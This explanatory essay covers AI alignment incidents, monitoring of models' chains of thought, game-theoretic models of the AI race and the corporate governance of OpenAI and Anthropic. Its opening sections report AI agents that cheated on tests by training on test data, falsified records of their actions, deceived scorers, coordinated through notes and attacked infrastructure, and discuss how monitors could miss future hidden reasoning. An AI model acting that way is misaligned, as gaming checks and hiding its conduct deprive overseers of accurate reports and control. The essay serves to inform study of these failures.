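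A further experiment came closer to the hope that AI systems will align their own successors. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Its method covered 65 per cent of the distance, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, reached 72 per cent. The weaker model therefore nearly matched Anthropic's own result on these tests, though that result still left more than a quarter of the distance uncovered.

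Chen and colleagues chose problems that were already easy to measure. They note that automated research is more dangerous where people must judge the work themselves and may miss errors. Even with clear scores and strict rules, the agents cheated in 39 of about 1,600 runs, for example by secretly training on test data. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement training on other tasks. This omission is important because OpenAI found that cheating grew during that kind of training. The study comes from researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic has published the software, so outsiders can repeat the work.

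In another encouraging result, OpenAI reports that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. METR did not check this figure. It suggests that good instructions can greatly reduce bad conduct, although a model that needs the right instructions to behave well is less reassuring than one that doesn't. Mowshowitz notes that METR also reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, and questioned its methods but agreed that the risk was low.

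### Watching what models think

A model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a hard problem. Researchers call this its chain of thought, and most of what anyone knows about the agents' motives in 2026 comes from reading it. OpenAI says its agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. A developer that can't fully control a model's goals could still catch it planning something harmful by reading its reasoning.

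But somebody has to read the reasoning in time. An OpenAI agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and OpenAI discovered the attack after an unusual use of credentials set off an alarm on 19 July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company didn't look for such cases until 23 July. AISI had nothing in place to watch its test as it ran, so it noticed its incident through general security monitoring. All three have promised closer monitoring, and OpenAI is using much more computing power to read its models' reasoning.

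Future models may also reveal less about their misbehaviour. Many of the agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The fakes were small trials and easy to spot. The agents made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, which would have given them away to anyone who read it. METR isn't sure why, but it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they have had little reason to learn to hide anything there. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show up in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of later models.

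AI agents also produce far more text than people can read. METR's investigators gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators were slow to catch, and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. In one case, Sol didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to its investigators, but wasn't confident that they would have noticed.

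### Results that should change people's minds

None of these models was superintelligent, they did limited harm, and people regained control of them. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that developers often fail to make today's models do what they intend, but only indirect evidence about superintelligence. A pessimist can say that the mistake behind the circling boat persists after ten years, in systems that can do much more damage. An optimist can reply that developers found these failures before anything terrible happened and now know what to fix. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes the pessimistic view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

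The next generation of models will be informative because both companies say they are working harder on alignment. KTVU reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, partly to work on alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Outside testers could give the new models impossible tasks, leave a real target within reach and switch off the filters, while using their own safeguards to prevent harm. If the models gave up and reported the problem, even after long reinforcement training, pessimists should become less confident that training can't instil what developers intend.

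The case for optimism would be weaker if new models did well on tests for known failures but still attacked targets they had identified as real. If monitors detected less cheating but the models' reasoning had also become less open, it would be hard to tell whether the models were cheating less.

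## How rivalry affects developers who mean well

Finding and correcting a model's faults takes time, and a developer with close rivals may fall behind if it takes that time. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how strong the pressure to hurry is and when well-meaning developers can resist it.

### How much safety a team gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

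Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A greedy team might think this, but so might a well-meaning one that expects its rival to set up a dictatorship.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

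s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), or 1 if that is more than 1.

Extra rivals make each team less careful because each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give when µ = 2, which means the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as complete safety would set a team back.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
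|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. There are exceptions to both patterns. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

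If enmity falls to zero, so does the risk when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, and when they know everything about them. For two teams that know only their own capability, the published formula still gives a risk of about 8 per cent. This seems to be a quirk of the solution Armstrong and colleagues chose, since a team that doesn't care who wins gains nothing by cutting safety and will choose total safety if the others do.

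They sum up this part of their argument as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". But their model defines s = 1 as total safety and assumes that any team can choose it. If the best known methods worked only 60 per cent of the time, teams with no rivalry between them would still face a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The model therefore measures only the danger that rivalry adds. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is already overwhelming without rivalry.

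### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

In that model some team always builds the system. The economist David Tan looks instead at the moment when a developer decides whether to deploy one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two developers, each of whom can reach AGI. Let p be the chance that the system is aligned, V the value of the prize, D what a catastrophe would cost each developer, and I the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, they can expect:

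- Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − p)D

The follower gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels D and leaves pV − I. A developer therefore prefers leading to following whenever V is more than I/p, however bad the catastrophe would be.

With I = 1 and p = 0.5, for example, a developer prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than 2. If D is 100, leading has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 102. Between 2 and 102, each developer would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the top of the range to 202 but leaves the bottom at 2, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

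Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason to wait rather than strike first. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect a developer from its rival's mistakes.

Tan also assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, according to the formula p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent, λ is the speed of learning and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.72. If λ were 0.5 a year, competition that brought deployment forward by four years, leaving one year for research instead of five, would lower the chance of alignment from 92 to 39 per cent. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Tan assumes that enough work would make a system almost perfectly safe.

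### The saviour premium

The cancellation depends on the two developers being equally safe. Suppose a developer believes that its own chance of alignment, p_self, is higher than its rival's, p_rival. Its expected results are now:

- Leading: p_self × V − (1 − p_self)D − I
- Following: −(1 − p_rival)D

The advantage of leading is the difference between them:

p_self × V − I + D(p_self − p_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the harm that a developer expects to prevent by going first. This term also depends on D, but here a worse catastrophe gives the developer more reason to hurry.

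With I = 1, D = 100, p_self = 0.6 and p_rival = 0.5, a developer that values the prize at V = 10 gets 6 − 40 − 1 = −35 from leading and −50 from following, so it leads. A developer that doesn't want the prize at all (V = 0) gets −41 from leading and still gets −50 from following. It also leads, although all it gains is a better chance that everyone survives.

If two founders don't care about the prize and are equally sure that they are safer than their rival, the one who cares more about catastrophe has more reason to enter the race. For example, a founder who puts the harm from a catastrophe at 5 has a premium of only 0.5, which is less than the investment, so he stays out. A founder who puts the harm at 100 enters, because his premium is larger than the investment.

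Both developers can believe they are the safer one, but at most one of them is right. If each in fact has a 50 per cent chance of success, neither reduces the danger by going first, and both have hurried towards a catastrophe they meant to prevent. The argument that careful people should build superintelligence first holds only if they really are safer, but the premium depends only on how much safer they believe they are.

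### If both could wait

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. Both would then get 0, which is much better than −35 or −41. The table below gives the expected results for the developer that doesn't want the prize, according to its own beliefs. If both go ahead, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 0 | −50 |
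| **Developer goes ahead** | −41 | −45.5 |

The developer should wait if its rival waits and go ahead if its rival goes ahead. With these numbers, it should go ahead only if it thinks the rival is more than about 90 per cent likely to do so. Even if the prize is worth 10, the threshold is about 82 per cent. A well-meaning developer should therefore race only if it is very suspicious of its rival, and it most needs a way to check what the rival is doing.

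In what game theorists call a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a rabbit if he thinks the other will leave. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a philosophy teacher argues that the AI race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom reaches W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if both sides hold back.

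Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe competition between states for superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Tan's suicide region fits this description because a developer who goes ahead anywhere in it ends up worse off than if nobody had, so two developers who could trust each other would both wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found conditions under which restraint is stable. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Mutual restraint is stable when

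c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. If both countries hold back, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 80 − c, so it gains only if c is below 20. At c = 30 it expects 50, so neither country has a reason to accelerate alone. But if one country accelerates anyway, the other does better by accelerating too, so both accelerating is also a stable outcome.

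The models' results differ mainly because of an assumption about the rival. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries that hold back avoid the cost c altogether. In Tan's model, the rival is already racing, so the danger exists whatever the developer does. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race under way. Holding back in their model is also a modest sort of cooperation, because one of the countries always builds AGI in the end.

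They also consider a longer contest in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if going slower also earns more each round. Companies probably earn more by accelerating, because the one with the best model gets the customers. In the example with c = 30, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint fails once acceleration earns about 1.1 more per round than restraint. That is small compared with a prize of 100, so everyday profits could undo an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise sustain. The threat of a permanent race after any breach can make restraint more stable, provided both sides earn more by holding back together than by accelerating together.

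In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also adds existential risks to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan predicted that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules about payoffs, and might speed it up if developers thought themselves safer than their rivals. But in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work, and Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. This is a small test, but it suggests that developers are not yet as certain of one another's plans as Tan assumes, though they may be later. A company that believes its rival is a few weeks from superintelligence has little time to find out whether it can trust that rival.

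### Honest mistakes by people who aren't competing

Having several developers would be dangerous even if none of them wanted to win. Suppose five developers care only about humanity and would happily let any of the others go first. Each studies the evidence and launches a superintelligence only if it concludes that launching would be better than not. They still face what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse.

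Suppose launching is worse than not launching by one standard deviation of the error developers make in judging the difference. If the errors follow a bell curve, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to launch. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all five refrain is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, which leaves a 58 per cent chance that at least one launches. With ten developers, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

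Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued for a principle of conformity: people in this position should give weight to the judgement of others who could act but don't. A developer who finds that four equally well-informed and well-meaning colleagues refuse to launch has good evidence that it is mistaken.

Deciding together works far better than deciding separately. If the five developers averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of a wrongful launch would fall to about 1 per cent. With a majority vote, it would be about 3 per cent. If each developer had a veto, it would be almost zero, but many good launches would also be blocked. If launching were one standard deviation better than not launching, all five would approve only 42 per cent of the time, whereas a majority would approve 97 per cent of the time.

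Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will make some of the same mistakes. This weakens the curse, because they are more likely to be right or wrong together, but it also makes averaging less useful. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a wrongful launch would be 16 per cent with or without a vote.

### What developers would like to be true

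So far the developers' errors have been as likely to make them too cautious as too bold. But people tend to look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept convenient ones more easily, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People can do this honestly and without noticing.

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. One student represented the injured man and the other the defendant. Although both could earn money by accurately predicting what the judge would award, those on the injured man's side predicted much larger awards. The gap was much smaller when the students learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

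A developer has stronger reasons than those students to prefer one answer. Money and status are among them, but a generous founder may also long for the cures that superintelligence could bring. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that building it quickly could let people in power live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. In a race, believing that one's own company is safer than the rest also makes an exciting and profitable job feel like a duty.

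Even a modest bias matters when several developers can act alone. If wishful thinking raises everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation, each of the five developers launches wrongly with probability 31 per cent instead of 16, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 58 to 84 per cent. Averaging their estimates also becomes less effective, because it can't remove a bias they share. The chance of a wrongful launch after averaging rises from about 1 per cent to about 13.

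People who think catastrophe is unlikely are also more likely to join the companies building superintelligence. Suppose 100 equally able people estimate the chance of catastrophe. The true figure is 30 per cent, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only those who put it below 20 per cent are willing to join a developer, about 16 will join, and their average estimate will be about 15 per cent. They may all be sincere. Their colleagues' agreement will reassure them, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because people with higher estimates chose not to join.

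This oversimplifies today's leaders, several of whom think the danger is considerable but believe that others would handle it worse. The field may therefore select for people who overrate their own carefulness, as well as people who underrate the danger. Employees also know things that outsiders don't, so their optimism may sometimes be justified.

A developer that wanted to guard against its own bias could write down, before training a model, which results would make it stop. It would then be like the students who read the file before they knew what they wanted it to show. It could also leave the final judgement to people who gain nothing from a launch.

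### A promise to leave the race

To address the problem of racing, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer team, and OpenAI's enmity towards the project it joined would effectively be zero. Both changes reduce the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The promise might also reassure a rival that qualified for OpenAI's help, because it would no longer have to fear OpenAI at the end of the race.

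It is hard to decide when the promise applies. OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival deserved its help, and it might be tempted to find that none did, since the saviour premium arises when a developer thinks its rival isn't safe enough. OpenAI would also need to know how close the rival was, which companies usually keep secret. If two developers were level, neither would clearly have come close first, yet a race is most dangerous then. It is also unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI could have forced it to keep the promise.

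Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out a new list of OpenAI's commitments in April. The list doesn't mention stepping aside for another project, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals here's what's changing* (2026) points out. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This could lead to useful joint pauses, but OpenAI would still be in the race after each one. The charter kept its old wording in June, so the company doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn its promise to step aside, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

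### Sharing the prize and paying for failure

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave everyone's payoffs unchanged. One of his alternatives is to share the prize. If the follower receives a fraction S of it, a developer prefers to lead only when V is more than I/((1 − 2S)p). At S = 0.5, being first brings no advantage. A windfall clause, which commits a developer to give away part of any enormous profits, could share the prize in this way if rivals received the money.

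But a small share has very little effect. In the earlier example with I = 1 and p = 0.5, a developer prefers to lead once the prize is worth 2 if the winner shares nothing. That threshold rises to 2.5 if the follower gets 10 per cent of the prize, and to only 10 if the follower gets 40 per cent. With D = 100, deployment is good for the two developers together only when the prize is worth more than 202. The winner would have to give up 49.5 per cent of the prize to raise the threshold that far. Amodei's offer to share some of the benefits with countries that join a democratic coalition might win allies, but it would have to be much more generous to stop a rival from racing.

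Sharing the prize also doesn't reduce the saviour premium. Suppose the developer with p_self = 0.6 and p_rival = 0.5 agrees to split a prize of 10 equally with its rival. It still leads, because leading gives it −38 and following gives it −47.5. It races mainly because it believes its rival is more dangerous, and it will keep racing until it stops believing that.

Tan's other proposal is to make the leader pay for deploying an unsafe system. Nobody would be left to collect the money after an extinction, so the leader would have to hand over a deposit beforehand. It would lose the deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan calculates that the liability would have to be twice D to make a developer as careful as both developers together would want it to be. He admits that nobody could pay this when D is the cost of global ruin,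 but argues that smaller sums would still discourage some reckless deployments.

Unlike a share of the prize, a penalty can in principle deter a well-meaning developer. In the example where V = 0, going first was 9 better than following, so a deposit that the developer was certain to lose would have to be worth more than 9. That is almost a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe, and far more than any company owns. A person who expects everyone to die without him is also unlikely to hold back for fear of bankruptcy. The certificate might work better than the deposit if the authorities could physically prevent deployment without one. But it would have to be based on a reliable safety test, and none yet exists for highly capable models.

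### What rivals need to know about each other

If the race is a stag hunt, developers need to be able to check that the others are waiting. But Armstrong and colleagues find that more knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, and Tan finds that it can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A leader who sees that its rival is years behind can take time to work on safety, but a developer who sees that a rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

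These findings conflict with the need for verification less than they seem to. In both cases the dangerous knowledge is about how capable a rival is, and checking whether a rival is keeping a promise requires less information. Inspectors could confirm that a company had stopped a training run without telling its competitors how good the model was. In practice it would be hard to separate the two kinds of information, since inspectors working inside a company would learn a great deal about its progress, and customers can see how good its released models are.

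*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued for limits partly to keep cautious companies from falling behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused some of its own work in September "at a real competitive cost". They also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. In a stag hunt, where each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to, such a statement is useful if others believe it. But they didn't propose a first limit, which would give inspectors a standard to check, or say who would check compliance, so rivals have only their word to rely on.

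### When competitors are allowed to cooperate

Companies that wanted to hold back together might also break the law. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint pause would do that. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that under American law, agreements to restrict output, divide up markets or exchange sensitive information could attract the authorities' attention. A company may stay away from a safety agreement to avoid being investigated, even if it would win in court.

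AI companies that agree to slow down for safety may break antitrust law, even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

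Cooperation is much safer legally when it doesn't require anyone to withhold a product. Companies can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or report accidents so that others don't repeat them. Several of the largest developers already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. But these activities do the least to slow a race, since a company can share its safety research and still release its next model as fast as it can.

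Until 2024 the US competition authorities had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. That year Anthropic asked for new guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect specific kinds of safety cooperation by law, or that regulators could explain more clearly what they permit. Such protection would need limits, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A government could reduce that danger by approving each agreement, publishing it and setting an end date.

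A law that slowed every company down would avoid the problem with competition law, because companies that obey an order aren't conspiring. Nor does it stop states from signing a treaty, so two governments that want to restrain their companies together only have to trust each other enough to do it.

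## Whether company structures protect safety from investors

Until a law or treaty slows every developer down, whoever controls each company decides whether it slows down. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave some of this power to people with no shares in the company, so that someone could put safety first when investors objected. These people need the legal authority to do this, and the company needs to survive when they use it.

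### OpenAI's free board

OpenAI had no shareholders when it began as a non-profit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first investors. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

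The non-profit's directors had no duty to increase profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. They could cancel a product, dismiss the chief executive or close the company if they thought humanity would be better off.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He had his job back five days later, although no court or shareholder vote had overruled the directors. According to *AI Corporate Governance & Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them owned valuable stakes in the for-profit arm, and a planned sale of some of these stakes was now in doubt. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, supplied its computing power and had a licence to use its technology, so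 the staff could soon have resumed the same work there.

The directors could therefore either take Altman back or keep control of a company with hardly any employees. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly said that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That would make sense if the work also stopped, but it would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders. This gave even a director who cared nothing about money a good reason to take Altman back.

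Nobody knows how many employees signed the threat because they wanted to protect their shares. Some were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had barely explained its decision. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the threat.

It is also unclear how much concern for safety motivated the board. According to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently part of the reason. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two explanations are hard to separate, because directors can't judge whether a company's products are safe if they can't trust what its chief executive tells them.

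The four directors who voted against Altman lost, and only one of them stayed on the board. Sutskever and other researchers later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

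Critics usually fear that the guardians of safety at a company will do too little because they depend on investors' money. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much and damage their own cause. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but in both, people with the legal right to decide lost to people who could work around them.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the limits on profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation's share was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury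 and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The Foundation also has the right to appoint every director of the company, a power that a 26 per cent stake would not normally give it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They agreed not to oppose it if certain conditions were met. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

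These powers are strong, but Fried and Reiter found that every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The conditions also let employees keep their shares, so a board that dismissed a popular chief executive could face another walkout.

The attorneys general may matter more than the boards, because they are elected, they have no shares to lose, and OpenAI can't drop the conditions without their agreement. But OpenAI could ask them to change the conditions. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), legal scholar Jesse Fried says he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI did so after struggling to sell shares at a good price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

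Private lawsuits have done less. Musk, who gave OpenAI much of its early money, argued that it had betrayed its charitable mission. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist notes that a separate antitrust question remained open.

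### What the law requires of Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set the relative weight of each. If the directors are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision, a court will accept it as long as a person of sound judgement could have approved it. The directors could probably defend either delaying a model for a year because it seemed dangerous or releasing it because the company needed the revenue.

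Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and in a private company they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company they need either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion, going public cut the cost of gaining the right to sue it on this ground from $22 billion to $2 million. A wealthy person worried about extinction could now buy enough shares. But the court would still defer to the directors in most cases, and people who might die in a catastrophe cannot sue over the balance unless they own enough shares.

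Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation permits its directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. Shareholders can still elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect some of its directors, and eventually most of them.

### Who controls the Trust

The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees must consult the directors and chief executive about new appointments. They can ask for company information, but Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to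 protect customers' secrets.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to replace enough directors to create a board that would dismiss him. The directors being replaced and the staff would know this was coming.

The Trust has also had trouble keeping its seats filled. In August 2026 it had only three members (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had just left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who hope for a job at the company have a reason to avoid a fight with it, though Cuéllar himself may have been independent as a trustee. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust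 now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The Trust's original design allowed three combinations of people to change it: the trustees and shareholders together, the trustees and directors together (until the Trust could elect most of the board), or a large enough majority of shareholders without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this last route a failsafe, and the majority it requires grows over time. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and think it makes a repeat of OpenAI's crisis much less likely, because trustees will back down before investors remove them. That reassures investors, but it is the design's main weakness for anyone who wants the trustees to stop a profitable but dangerous project.

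Anthropic's prospectus, published for investors in October 2026, shifted much of the power to its founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. The Paypers reports that the founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, so four founders with a combined stake of about 6 per cent can outvote all other shareholders. The founders can't elect the directors whom the Trust chooses, but they have the deciding votes in electing the rest of the board.

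Employees receive another class of shares, with votes only on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, outside investors would struggle to remove the trustees, but the managers whom the trustees are supposed to check could remove them with their staff's support.

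The special share held by Anthropic's founders will end once most of them have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, which would slow a hostile buyer. For now, Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

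### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and trading began on 19 November. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). About $91.6 billion of this went to Anthropic before costs. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was raising another $26 billion through a private sale at the same price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the buyers in that sale were to include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares of their own. Those shares brought in nearly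 $2 billion but were only about 1.4 per cent of the founders' holdings.

Anthropic told investors that they might lose money for the sake of its mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warned it might delay or abandon opportunities, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders. These warnings help a board that wants to be careful, because investors who bought shares after reading them will find it harder to claim that Anthropic misled them.

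Investors can still pressure the company without winning a vote. If they sell their shares, employees become poorer and the company finds it harder to raise money. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's market value had slipped towards $1 trillion within ten days of its first day of trading. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision. The staff's attitude matters a great deal if employees can stop a board, as they did at OpenAI, and newer employees may care less about safety than those who joined before Anthropic had a product to sell.

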